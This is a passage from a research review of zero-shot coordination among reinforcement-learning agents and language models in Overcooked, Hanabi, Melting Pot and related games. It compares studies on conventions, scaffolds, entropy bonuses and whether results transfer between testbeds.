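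Conversation changes what Overcooked tests. In OvercookedV2, a cook who knows the recipe has to reveal it through a button, an invented code or the cooking itself. In Collab-Overcooked, the cook can say it, and the researchers supply a fixed format for requests. The cooks don't need to agree on a code, but they still have to decide what to ask for and when. All teams in the main comparison could talk, so the scores do not show how much talking helped.

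### Hanabi with three levels of help

In Hanabi, players cannot talk freely, and they need to remember what each hint has revealed before they can work out what it implies. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, gave 17 models, mostly from 2025, different amounts of help with this. Teams of two to five copies of a model played ten games at each team size, and every model faced the same shuffles. The researchers named their set-ups after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

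- *Watson* describes the current position, including the other players' hands and what hints have directly told each player.
- *Sherlock* adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, general advice on strategy, and an instruction to estimate probabilities before choosing a move.
- *Mycroft* leaves the deductions to the model, which receives its own notes from its previous turn.

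For example, if a red hint marks only Ana's second card, Watson shows that this card is red. Sherlock also shows that her other cards are not red, much like the record of hints in the standard observation for trained agents.

In Watson, models that write out their reasoning before answering generally scored above 13 points out of 25, and the other models scored below 10. In Sherlock, the best models averaged about 15 to 18. Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 in teams of three and 17.4 in teams of four, while OpenAI's o3 was half a point ahead of it in teams of two. Off-belief learning agents average about 24 in two-player games. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores that people had logged on the board game website BoardGameGeek, and the best models reached roughly the lower quartile of those scores.

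The language models' Hanabi scores would probably be lower under the standard rules. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing the third life, but under Bard and colleagues' rules those teams score 0. Hayler and colleagues raise this objection and add that the strongest results depend on deductions that the game software supplies.

In Mycroft, which leaves out those deductions, o3 lost 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade its own notes and Grok-3-mini's against the true state of the game. Grok-3-mini's notes received 0.46 out of 1 and o4-mini's 0.25. The losses in Mycroft show that tracking hints is a real part of the game. The trained agents in Tessera and colleagues' audit barely needed memory, probably because the software recorded the hints for them.

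Ramesh and colleagues tested mixed teams of one pair of models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini, again in Mycroft. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini produced a score between these averages, a gain of about 1.7 points in five-player games. By contrast, separately trained reinforcement learning agents can score over 20 points with copies of themselves but under 3 with each other.

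Agashe and colleagues found something similar with an older model. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 points with a copy of itself, 15.0 with a level-1 off-belief learning agent and 12.0 with a level-4 agent. However, each average comes from only three games.

One explanation is that language models rely on the literal content of hints or on widely published conventions, so they rarely use private codes. But Ramesh and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and both their models received the same instructions. Their scoring rule may also hide some miscoordination. A team that misreads hints late in the game and loses its third life keeps the points for the cards it has already played, so the mistake lowers its score less than it would under the standard rules.

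### Opposite conventions that both seem natural

To isolate coordination failures, Hayler and colleagues used nine small games that need little planning or memory. They instructed the models to aim for a high score with partners that had been developed independently.

In Cat and Dog, Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal or signal it for free with a light. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, failed at this game. As Alice, Gemini noted that neither meaning for the light was inherently better. To avoid losing 5 points, it still decided that turning the light on usually means the first option, cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an active signal is a warning, so the light's "natural" meaning was dog.

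Some models did not use a consistent code. Grok 4.1 Fast, also from 2025, turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. If Bob guesses after such a signal, the team scores 0 on average.

To test whether a model would at least agree with itself about what is natural, the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then showed Bob the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell them apart. Being told that its partner thought the same way made the model more confident but did not give it a usable code.

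The same kind of failure occurred in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life, so a single wrong play reduces the score to 0. In many failed games, the player receiving a hint assumed the Good Touch Principle, a convention under which players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play, but the player giving the hint had not followed it. Knowing a published convention can thus hurt a team if only one player applies it.

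#### When labels help and when they mislead

The theory of zero-shot coordination usually assumes that players share no labels, but language models read the names of cards and actions. Hayler and colleagues studied the consequences partly with "code agents", where the model writes a program before the game begins. Each program can play either seat, and the researchers pair programs that were written separately.

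In one small card game, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can play A, B or C. Playing B earns a guaranteed 8 points. Playing A for one card and C for the other can earn 10, but only if the second player knows which letter stands for which card. The two possible codes are equally good, so players without shared labels should play B. Programs written by different language models averaged 9.5 points, because the models matched A with 1 and C with 2.

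A second version of the game changes the payoffs so that only the opposite code, A for 2 and C for 1, can always earn 10. The average for programs written by different models fell to 6.5, even though having only one best code should make the game easier. It fell because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical and numerical order.

Labels did not enable the programs to coordinate well with other programs in Cat and Dog. Programs averaged 9.75 points with themselves, 2.4 with another program by the same model and −0.5 with a program by a different model, the same pattern as in ordinary self-play training. Many programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which reverses the code. Alphabetical order would also change in translation, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

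#### Stronger models and more reasoning

The next table shows how often three models from 2026 chose to show Bob the animal, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, Claude Opus 5 the most. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, nearly always chose it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse. For GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because it more often led the model to assume a shared convention. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will account for the possibility that a stranger doesn't share its conventions.

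#### Shared written principles

Independent developers could agree to give their models the same short text about coordination. Hayler and colleagues wrote one that expresses the idea behind Other-Play as an instruction to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The model should check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether the players could swap roles.

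The researchers tested the written principles in Cat and Dog with all 16 ordered pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, including pairs of copies. Without the principles, the pairings averaged 3.3 points. Examples of good coordination from other games raised the average to 4.3, but some pairs still failed. With the principles, every pairing scored exactly 5, the value of showing the animal. Each pairing played only five games.

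The principles worked less well elsewhere. For six of the nine games, the table gives the share of runs that ended in a serious failure when two copies of a model played together.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | With principles | GPT-5.2, without | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog over ten rounds, with other labels | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
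| Card game with one best code | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Card game with two equal codes | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Crossing a bridge that breaks if both players stay on it | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Passing in a narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

At the bridge, players who avoid arbitrary roles can end up waiting for each other. In the ten-round game, the zero failure rate came with a large loss of points. Two strangers can try a code in the first round, see whether it works and use it for the rest of the game. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points this way, but with the principles it paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

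Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to write a shorter text that instructs models to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. Across the small games, it improved Grok 4.1 Fast more than the hand-written text did, but neither text raised scores in the reduced Hanabi. A general warning against arbitrary codes can stop a model from using one, but Hanabi players still need an efficient way to share information.

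### Language models in social dilemmas

Better coordination would not remove the incentive to leave work to others. Guo and colleagues tested this with newer models in OpenSocialJax, their version of two Melting Pot worlds with changing maps and hidden rules. They mention two related earlier studies. In GovSim (2024), societies of language models often used up a shared resource, and Mosquera and colleagues (2025) used Melting Pot itself to test agents that combined language models with other components.

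The main experiment used eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 from 2026, each playing in a team of five copies of itself. At each step, a model received a description of the 11 by 11 tiles around it, what it had seen others do, and evidence about the rules from its own actions. It could edit its notes but could not send messages. Before each new trial on the same map, it condensed the notes into a short list of lessons.

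In OpenCleanup, where players have to discover which tools clean the river, almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and kept its gains, but several other models' returns peaked in the second trial and then declined. Over time, fewer agents did the cleaning. The agents had learned nearly all the tool recipes they would ever know by the second trial, so the decline was not due to forgetting how to clean.

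In OpenHarvest, where apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare, every model did better than a script that eats apples as fast as possible, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did clearly better. Every team eventually used up the apples, including the strongest model's, even though that model discussed the conflict between individual and group interests in its notes.

The researchers also had five different models play together. In OpenCleanup, one cooperative agent kept the river usable, though this lowered its own return. In OpenHarvest, a cooperative agent could not save the orchard. The difference makes sense, since one player can clean a river for everybody but cannot make up for four others who keep picking apples. Because each world had only three maps and rule sets, the ranking of models is less certain than the general pattern.

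Agents in these worlds could not make promises or persuade others to share the work. The Concordia contest made this possible by moving Melting Pot's test procedure into text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Players state in ordinary language what they want to do. A program called the game master determines what happens, sends the players their observations, and computes their scores.

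The contest kept Melting Pot's background populations and its two modes, resident and visitor, in which the submitted agents were the majority and the minority respectively. Background players might be naively altruistic, stubborn, or willing to cooperate only if others did. Teams developed their agents in public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents in new ones. They ranked the agents with Elo ratings, a system from chess based on pairwise comparisons, and the top five played one another in a final round.

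Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent can do well only by finding gains for others as well as itself. This choice responds to a weakness in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, where agents could earn high scores by eliminating strangers. It also narrows the test, which does not show whether an agent would exploit people when it could gain by doing so.

Agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Being able to talk was therefore not enough to solve the problem that teams failed to solve in OpenHarvest, since a stubborn player can understand a proposal and still reject it. Concordia also has a source of error that the grid worlds don't, because a language model helps to simulate the world and may treat similar actions differently.

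### How much depends on the scaffold

In all three testbeds, language models seem better at understanding the environment than at choosing how to act with other players. Agashe and colleagues tested this directly with 198 multiple-choice questions about positions in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the questions about the environment correctly, but fewer than 40% of those about the best next move for the team. The agents in OpenSocialJax similarly discovered rules without learning to preserve apples.

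Scaffolds can change scores as much as a better model can. In Agashe and colleagues' Hanabi scaffold, GPT-4-turbo interpreted its partner's actions before choosing a move, then checked the move for fatal mistakes. The model averaged 13.3 points with both steps, 10.3 without the interpretation step and 4.3 without either. Without the check, it lost all three lives in every game, which would score 0 under the standard rules.

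The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play five-player Hanabi ten times from the same shuffled deck with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 points with the Watson prompt, 14.5 with one from an earlier benchmark called SPIN-Bench, and 16.1 with Sherlock. Removing the list of possible cards from the SPIN-Bench prompt raised the average to 15.4, so extra information does not always help. Most models without a separate reasoning phase scored lower with Sherlock than with Watson, apparently because the longer instructions confused them.

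It is hard to give a model a single Hanabi score, as results for DeepSeek-R1 show. SPIN-Bench reported 6 points in two-player games, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. With Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies, the model averaged below 10 even when given a description of the human conventions. The partners, prompts and scoring rules all differ, so these figures do not show how much each one affects the score.

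Further help also adds less when a model already has a good scaffold. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini propose five moves per turn and choose among them, which raised its Watson scores by about 1.5 points in teams of three to five, but its Sherlock scores by only 0.1 points. Sampling more answers did not close the remaining gap with trained Hanabi agents.

Comparisons between models are most informative when the scaffold stays the same, as in OpenSocialJax. The Concordia organisers instead kept the language model the same and had teams submit only scaffolds, so no team could win by paying for a stronger model. Neither arrangement fully represents how products from different companies would meet, since they may differ in both model and scaffold. Hayler and colleagues used simple, general-purpose scaffolds for this reason, and their models still failed.

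Training on Hanabi can also produce large gains without a change of scaffold. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, by reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples from o3's games. Another language model had rated the possible moves in each example. Qwen3-4B's Sherlock score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3, within 3 points of o4-mini. Its score in Mycroft, where the model had to keep track of the game on its own, rose from about 1.7 to 8.3. The training also improved results on some tasks outside Hanabi.

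## Experiments that test transfer between testbeds

A finding can carry over from one testbed to another in several senses. An agent trained in one may play well in the other. A training method that outperforms others in one may also do so in the other, after fresh training. Or a cause of failure identified in one may also explain failures in the other. Each claim needs separate evidence. An Overcooked agent cannot play Hanabi, because its network takes a picture of a kitchen as input, but its training method might still work there. And a method may help in both games for different reasons, in which case its success is weak evidence about why agents fail.

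### Moving an agent to a new kitchen

Most of the Overcooked agents described so far trained and played in the same layout. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested whether an agent can handle a new kitchen and a new partner at the same time. Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed. Cross-Environment Cooperation does the reverse. The agent only ever trains with a copy of itself, but the kitchen changes from game to game. Training maximises

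E[S(π, π, m)],

where π is the agent's policy, m is a kitchen drawn at random, and S is the team's score.

Jha and colleagues use a small game to illustrate why training in new kitchens might prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid, and the team earns points for as long as they occupy two different green squares. On a fixed grid, one pair learns that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, another pair learns the opposite, and the pairs fail when mixed. If the squares and starting positions keep changing, such a rule no longer works. Agents trained this way earned 93.1% of the maximum reward with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen. A perfect partner would have earned 95.5%, because it takes a few steps to reach the squares.

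For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that generates kitchens:

1. It picks one of the five original layouts and keeps only the walls and floor.
2. It places a pot, onions, plates and a serving point where a cook can reach them, then adds a second set on any free stretch of wall.
3. It puts the cooks in random places, one on each side if a counter divides the kitchen.
4. It rotates about half the kitchens by 90 degrees and rejects any whose equipment stands exactly where it does in a test kitchen.

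The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained six Cross-Environment Cooperation agents on kitchens it generated and compared them with agents trained by ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which pairs the agent with a partly random partner and trains it to predict that partner's moves. The comparison agents had trained in the five original layouts, but the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents still had the highest average cross-play score there, about 131 points. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero.

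High cross-play scores could mean that all six runs had learned the same habit, such as always going clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different methods. They used the scores to simulate a population of designers who gradually switch to whichever method does better, and the population moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or a version with extra training in the test kitchen. The extra training raised scores in the kitchen where it took place but lowered them in new ones.

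Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with Cross-Environment Cooperation agents scored more than teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents but less than teams with E3T agents, which had done worse with program partners. Yet people rated the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents higher than E3T, describing them as more adaptable and less frustrating. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, even when this sometimes lowered the score. This habit plausibly transfers because it is useful in almost any kitchen, but it is a modest form of cooperation.

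#### Kitchens with unfamiliar walls

The test kitchens were only partly new, because every training kitchen had the same walls as one of them. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, where agents train without access to the test kitchens or their walls. Their generator places up to 15 walls and one or two of each kind of equipment. They compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens, and tested the agents in the five original layouts and in 32 others made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simpler ones. The table gives the average scores of agents playing with copies of themselves.

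| Choice of training kitchens | Original layouts | Transformed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Repeating the most instructive kitchens | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradually editing earlier kitchens | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A second network learns to design them | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original layouts themselves | 216.8 | – |

The best of the four methods delivered less than one soup per game in the original layouts. Its agents did little better than a randomly moving cook when paired with unfamiliar partners. But they could hardly cook in the new kitchens anyway, so this result is weak evidence about coordination.

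In a later version of the paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in the 32 transformed layouts. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. This preliminary check suggests that what the agents had learned depended heavily on the walls of the five original kitchens.

Agents may still be able to learn to cook in unfamiliar kitchens. Those in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge trained for only about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for Jha and colleagues' agents, and about a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to complete. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, avoided impossible kitchens by generating 6,000 and checking that a cook could reach everything in each one. Their program also chooses the agent's partner from frozen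 earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, it keeps a list of the kitchens where the team scored lowest, and it favours the partner with the lowest score on its list. In five unseen kitchens, agents trained this way did better with a human proxy than agents trained with three other methods.

Varying partners and kitchens together does not always help. When Jha and colleagues combined their method with E3T's partly random partners, the average cross-play score in the original layouts fell from 131 to 28. They think the combination made training too noisy for the size of the network and the time available.

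All of these experiments use only Overcooked. Jha and colleagues mention Hanabi as a promising next step, but it is unclear what the Hanabi equivalent of a new kitchen would be. A new shuffle would not be enough, because Hanabi already shuffles the deck before every game and self-play agents still develop incompatible codes, since a colour code works with any shuffle. The closest equivalent is arguably Other-Play, which gives the players new colour names in each game.

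### From Hanabi to a guessing game

Language models can move between games more easily, because they read and write text in all of them. Ramesh and colleagues therefore tested whether Qwen3-4B, the small model they had trained on Hanabi, had become better at cooperating in general. They used a group guessing game in which ten copies of a model each propose a whole number. The group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many players there are.

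Each model played two sets of 200 games. The original model won 61.0% and 60.5% of them, and the Hanabi-trained model won 73.0% and 71.5%. If the games were independent, this difference of 11 to 12 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the gain came from cooperation. Suppose the target is 500 and all ten players start with 40, totalling 400. If every player responds to "too low" by adding 20, the total jumps to 600. If they all then subtract 20, they return to 400 and can keep alternating until the game ends. But if each player subtracts only 10, half the previous step, the ten guesses of 50 add up to 500. One person searching for a number alone would also halve the step. A group can therefore win without any member thinking about the others, provided they remember earlier rounds and adjust carefully.

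The model's other results fit this explanation. Its accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%, and it followed instructions slightly better. Its average score on a mathematics competition rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. Training on Hanabi may have made the model better at keeping track of a changing situation, which would also help in the guessing game, but it apparently did not much improve the model's reasoning in general.

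Ramesh and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original. A stronger comparison would include a copy trained for as long on a single-player game that requires similar note-keeping. If that copy improved as much in the guessing game, cooperation would not be needed to explain the gain. The ten players were also identical, so the experiment does not show whether the trained model had become better at working with unfamiliar partners.

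### One training setting in Hanabi and Overcooked

The clearest test of whether a method's advantage transfers involves a setting that most reinforcement learning programs already have. The entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. Entropy is

−Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all available actions. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. A number α sets the weight of the bonus. Designers usually keep it small, just large enough that the agent continues to explore.

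Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that a larger entropy bonus can stop separate training runs from settling on different conventions. In their simplest example, two players choose A, B or C at the same moment. They earn 2 points if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if either chooses C. Ordinary training leads each pair to settle on A or B and earn 2 points. Players from different runs then match only half the time and average 0, so they would do better choosing C.

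When training settles down, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the average reward that action earns with the current partner. The formula has the same form as the one in off-belief learning, with α in place of the temperature. With a large α, neither player can commit firmly to A or B. If the partner chooses each of them with probability p, choosing A earns

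2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p,

while C always earns 1. So C becomes the most likely choice. At α = 1.2, the players end up choosing A and B 28% of the time each and C 44% of the time. After training, the researchers make each agent always take its most likely action, which here means C every time. At α = 1.0, the runs still split between A and B.

Forkel and colleagues proved that, for every Dec-POMDP, training with α above some threshold reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats equivalent options alike. The proof assumes that the program stores a separate probability for every possible history and calculates each improvement exactly. Programs with neural networks do neither, so the researchers tested the idea with IPPO, a standard algorithm.

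The table shows average Hanabi scores with α = 0.01 and with a larger bonus, which was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Larger bonus, self-play | Larger bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

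With two players, the standard algorithm did slightly better than the researchers' own version of off-belief learning, which scored 24.30 in cross-play. Separate runs seem more likely to have arrived at compatible conventions than to have given up conventions, since level-1 off-belief learning agents, which have none, score only about 21. Forkel and colleagues tested agents only with other trained agents, so it is still unknown whether people could follow these conventions.

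The size of the improvement is uncertain, because results with a small bonus vary a lot. Another four runs with two players and α = 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. The score with the larger bonus also depends on how far training is set to rely on the agent's own estimates of future reward. When training relied slightly more on these estimates, the cross-play score at α = 0.05 fell from 24.48 to 16.18. Forkel and colleagues suggest that inaccurate estimates can favour one of several equivalent conventions.

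In Overcooked, cross-play scores again approached self-play scores as the bonus grew. In some kitchens, cross-play scores were still rising at α = 0.5, at least five times the largest value the researchers knew of in earlier Overcooked studies. Differences in α could partly explain why teams have reported such different cross-play scores for ordinary self-play in the same kitchen.

The method's advantage transfers from Hanabi to Overcooked, but the reasons may differ. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, and the theorem explains how a large bonus discourages codes that single out one colour. Most Overcooked kitchens have few such symmetries. But cooks that often move at random leave plates in odd places and block each other's paths, which gives their partners practice in many more situations. The bonus may therefore help in Hanabi by preventing incompatible conventions and in Overcooked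 by improving state coverage. Forkel and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two effects.

### Yokai, a game where the same remedy fails

Results from a third cooperative game, Yokai, show that the advantage has limits. Players secretly look at face-down cards, move them around and leave hints, trying to group the cards by colour. Wolski and colleagues compared versions of Other-Play on a testbed based on this game. The testbed shares some of its creators with the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.

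When Forkel and colleagues raised the entropy bonus in Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only once the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Their version of Cat and Dog suggests why. It differs from the original only in its payoffs: the team earns 1 point if Bob declines to guess, and showing him the animal costs either 3 or 8 points. At α = 8, the formula above implies that a Bob who has seen the animal still guesses correctly only 71% of the time, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and declines 23% of the time. His turn is worth

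0.71 × 10 − 0.06 × 10 + 0.23 × 1 ≈ 6.8 points.

If showing the animal loses 3 points, the average result is still a gain of about 3.8, so Alice prefers it to ending the game. If it loses 8, the average is about −1.2, and Alice learns to end the game. After training, Bob would guess correctly every time, so showing him the animal would earn 2 points even after the 8-point loss, but Alice learned her choice with an unreliable partner. A large bonus can thus keep players from learning plans that work only if both carry them out precisely, and Yokai may require many such plans.

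Forkel and colleagues found another weakness in a game like the lever game. Two options each give 3 points if both players choose the same one, and a third gives 2. With a large bonus, agents learn to treat the two better options alike, but not to avoid them. Agents that have not trained together then choose between those two at random and average 1.5 points, when they could have got 2 from the third option.

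In Wolski and colleagues' experiments with Other-Play in Yokai, agents did better with a moderate bonus (α = 0.05) than with a smaller one (α = 0.01) for every type of network tested. Networks with memory also did much better than networks without it, whereas memory hardly helped in the Hanabi audit.

These results show that the ranking of methods in Hanabi need not hold in Yokai. A large entropy bonus did best in the Hanabi comparison but was of little use in Yokai, even though the two games both have shared rewards and hidden cards and are about as similar as testbeds get. The results do not establish a complete ranking for Yokai, because the two studies did not compare the bonus, Other-Play and off-belief learning under the same conditions.

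### From shared rewards to mixed motives

Moving to Melting Pot also changes the players' goals. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested one method, MRDG, with both kinds of goals. MRDG stores what other agents saw and did during training. When the agent later faces a similar situation, MRDG looks up how the others acted, and a second network uses those actions to set part of the agent's decision network. The agent can thus change how it plays without further training.

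Wang and colleagues compared MRDG with three earlier methods. RPM trains agents alongside saved policies of varying quality. CSP sorts teammates into types and uses a matching response for each. ODITS condenses a teammate's behaviour into a few numbers that guide the agent's decisions. The first row of the table comes from combat games based on *StarCraft II*, the second from Overcooked and the rest from Melting Pot.

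| Test | MRDG | RPM | CSP | ODITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat, win rate | 76% | 41% | 58% | 29% |
| Coordination Ring | 205 | 158 | 162 | 155 |
| Clean Up | 233 | 152 | 87 | 18 |
| Chicken | 34 | 27 | 26 | 20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 | 13.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Rationalizable Coordination | 2.06 | 1.65 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Pure Coordination | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

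MRDG comes first in every test, which is the best evidence so far that a method's advantage can persist when incentives change. The order of the other methods varies. CSP clearly beats RPM in combat and roughly ties with it in Overcooked, but falls far behind it in most of the Melting Pot games. CSP does just as badly in Pure Coordination, where the players' interests coincide, so something about Melting Pot besides conflict between the players, such as the limited view, must also be responsible.

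Wang and colleagues present their work as a test of adaptation to new tasks as well as new players. Their Overcooked agents did face a new task, since they trained in four of the original kitchens and played in the fifth, Coordination Ring. Their Melting Pot agents trained on all six substrates, so only the co-players were new. The Overcooked scores are surprisingly high for agents trained in just four kitchens, given how badly agents did in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. If the test partners already knew Coordination Ring, they may have been responsible for much of the score.

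It is also unclear whether the learning agent ever had to weigh its own interest against anyone else's in Melting Pot. It would not have had to if Wang and colleagues trained it there to maximise a reward shared by the whole team, as the formal description of MRDG assumes.

Some studies openly remove the conflict between players' rewards. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained agents that learn a model of their world, practise inside it and exchange messages. The study used four Melting Pot games, including two versions of Collaborative Cooking, but replaced the individual rewards with their sum and left out the test scenarios with unfamiliar players. Agents that exchanged messages did better than agents that could not, but this result only covers teams that train together for a shared reward.

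If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier receive the sum of their rewards, each gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The same is true in the report's examples of Chicken and Stag Hunt, so an agent that cooperates in these versions may never have had a reason to defect.

### Whether the causes of failure carry over

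A diagnosis transfers if changing the supposed cause has a similar effect in another testbed. By this standard, there is fairly good evidence that the diagnosis of incompatible conventions transfers between cooperative games. Language models that chose opposite signals in Cat and Dog also misread each other's hints in a reduced Hanabi. Other-Play, which is designed to remove arbitrary codes, raised cross-play scores in all six of the new OvercookedV2 layouts tested. Several of those scores remained below zero, so identifying the right problem in one game does not guarantee an adequate solution in another.

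It is harder to test whether narrow experience causes failure in both Overcooked and Hanabi. In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues found that training in more varied kitchens helped agents that had only played with themselves, which suggests that narrow experience is a cause there. In Hanabi, the methods that broaden experience, such as a large entropy bonus or training all levels of k-level reasoning together, also affect conventions. An experiment could separate the effect of broader experience from the effect on conventions by keeping the entropy bonus small and starting Hanabi games from positions saved from other runs, as Gessler and colleagues did in Overcooked. If incompatible conventions are the main problem, cross-play scores should hardly improve.

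The evidence for Melting Pot is even weaker. Agents that had never met a defector did badly with defectors in some of its games, which resembles the effect of narrow experience in Overcooked. But an agent could just as well learn to defect from wider experience.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test the same agents in Overcooked, Hanabi and Melting Pot, but a language model could play all three. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Hanabi, another on Overcooked and a third on a solitary game with similar demands on memory and planning, using the same amount of computation for each. They would then test each one in all three testbeds, playing with copies of itself, with models from other developers and with people. If the Hanabi-trained model did better in Overcooked than the one trained on the solitary game, that would be evidence of a transferable ability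 to cooperate, especially if its lead was larger with unfamiliar partners than with copies of itself.

For reinforcement learning, the practical way to test transfer is to retrain each method in every testbed. Researchers would need to either choose the settings in one testbed and keep them for the others, or give every method the same number of tuning attempts. Otherwise, a method might seem to transfer only because someone had tuned it for each game.

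Incentives should change gradually instead of all at once. Each player could receive

(1 − w) × own reward + w × average reward of all players,

where w runs from 0 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 4 − 2w for defecting. A player facing a defector gets 2w for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better choice in both cases once w exceeds one half. Agents that start to cooperate around that point were probably responding to their incentives. If they still fail at w = 1, when everyone receives the same reward, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in poor skills or incompatible conventions.

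Experimenters could change Overcooked so that only the cook who delivers the soup gets the 20 points. Each cook would then have a reason to leave the onions to the other. An agent that had learned to cooperate in the ordinary kitchen would face something like the choice in Clean Up, without having to learn a new environment.
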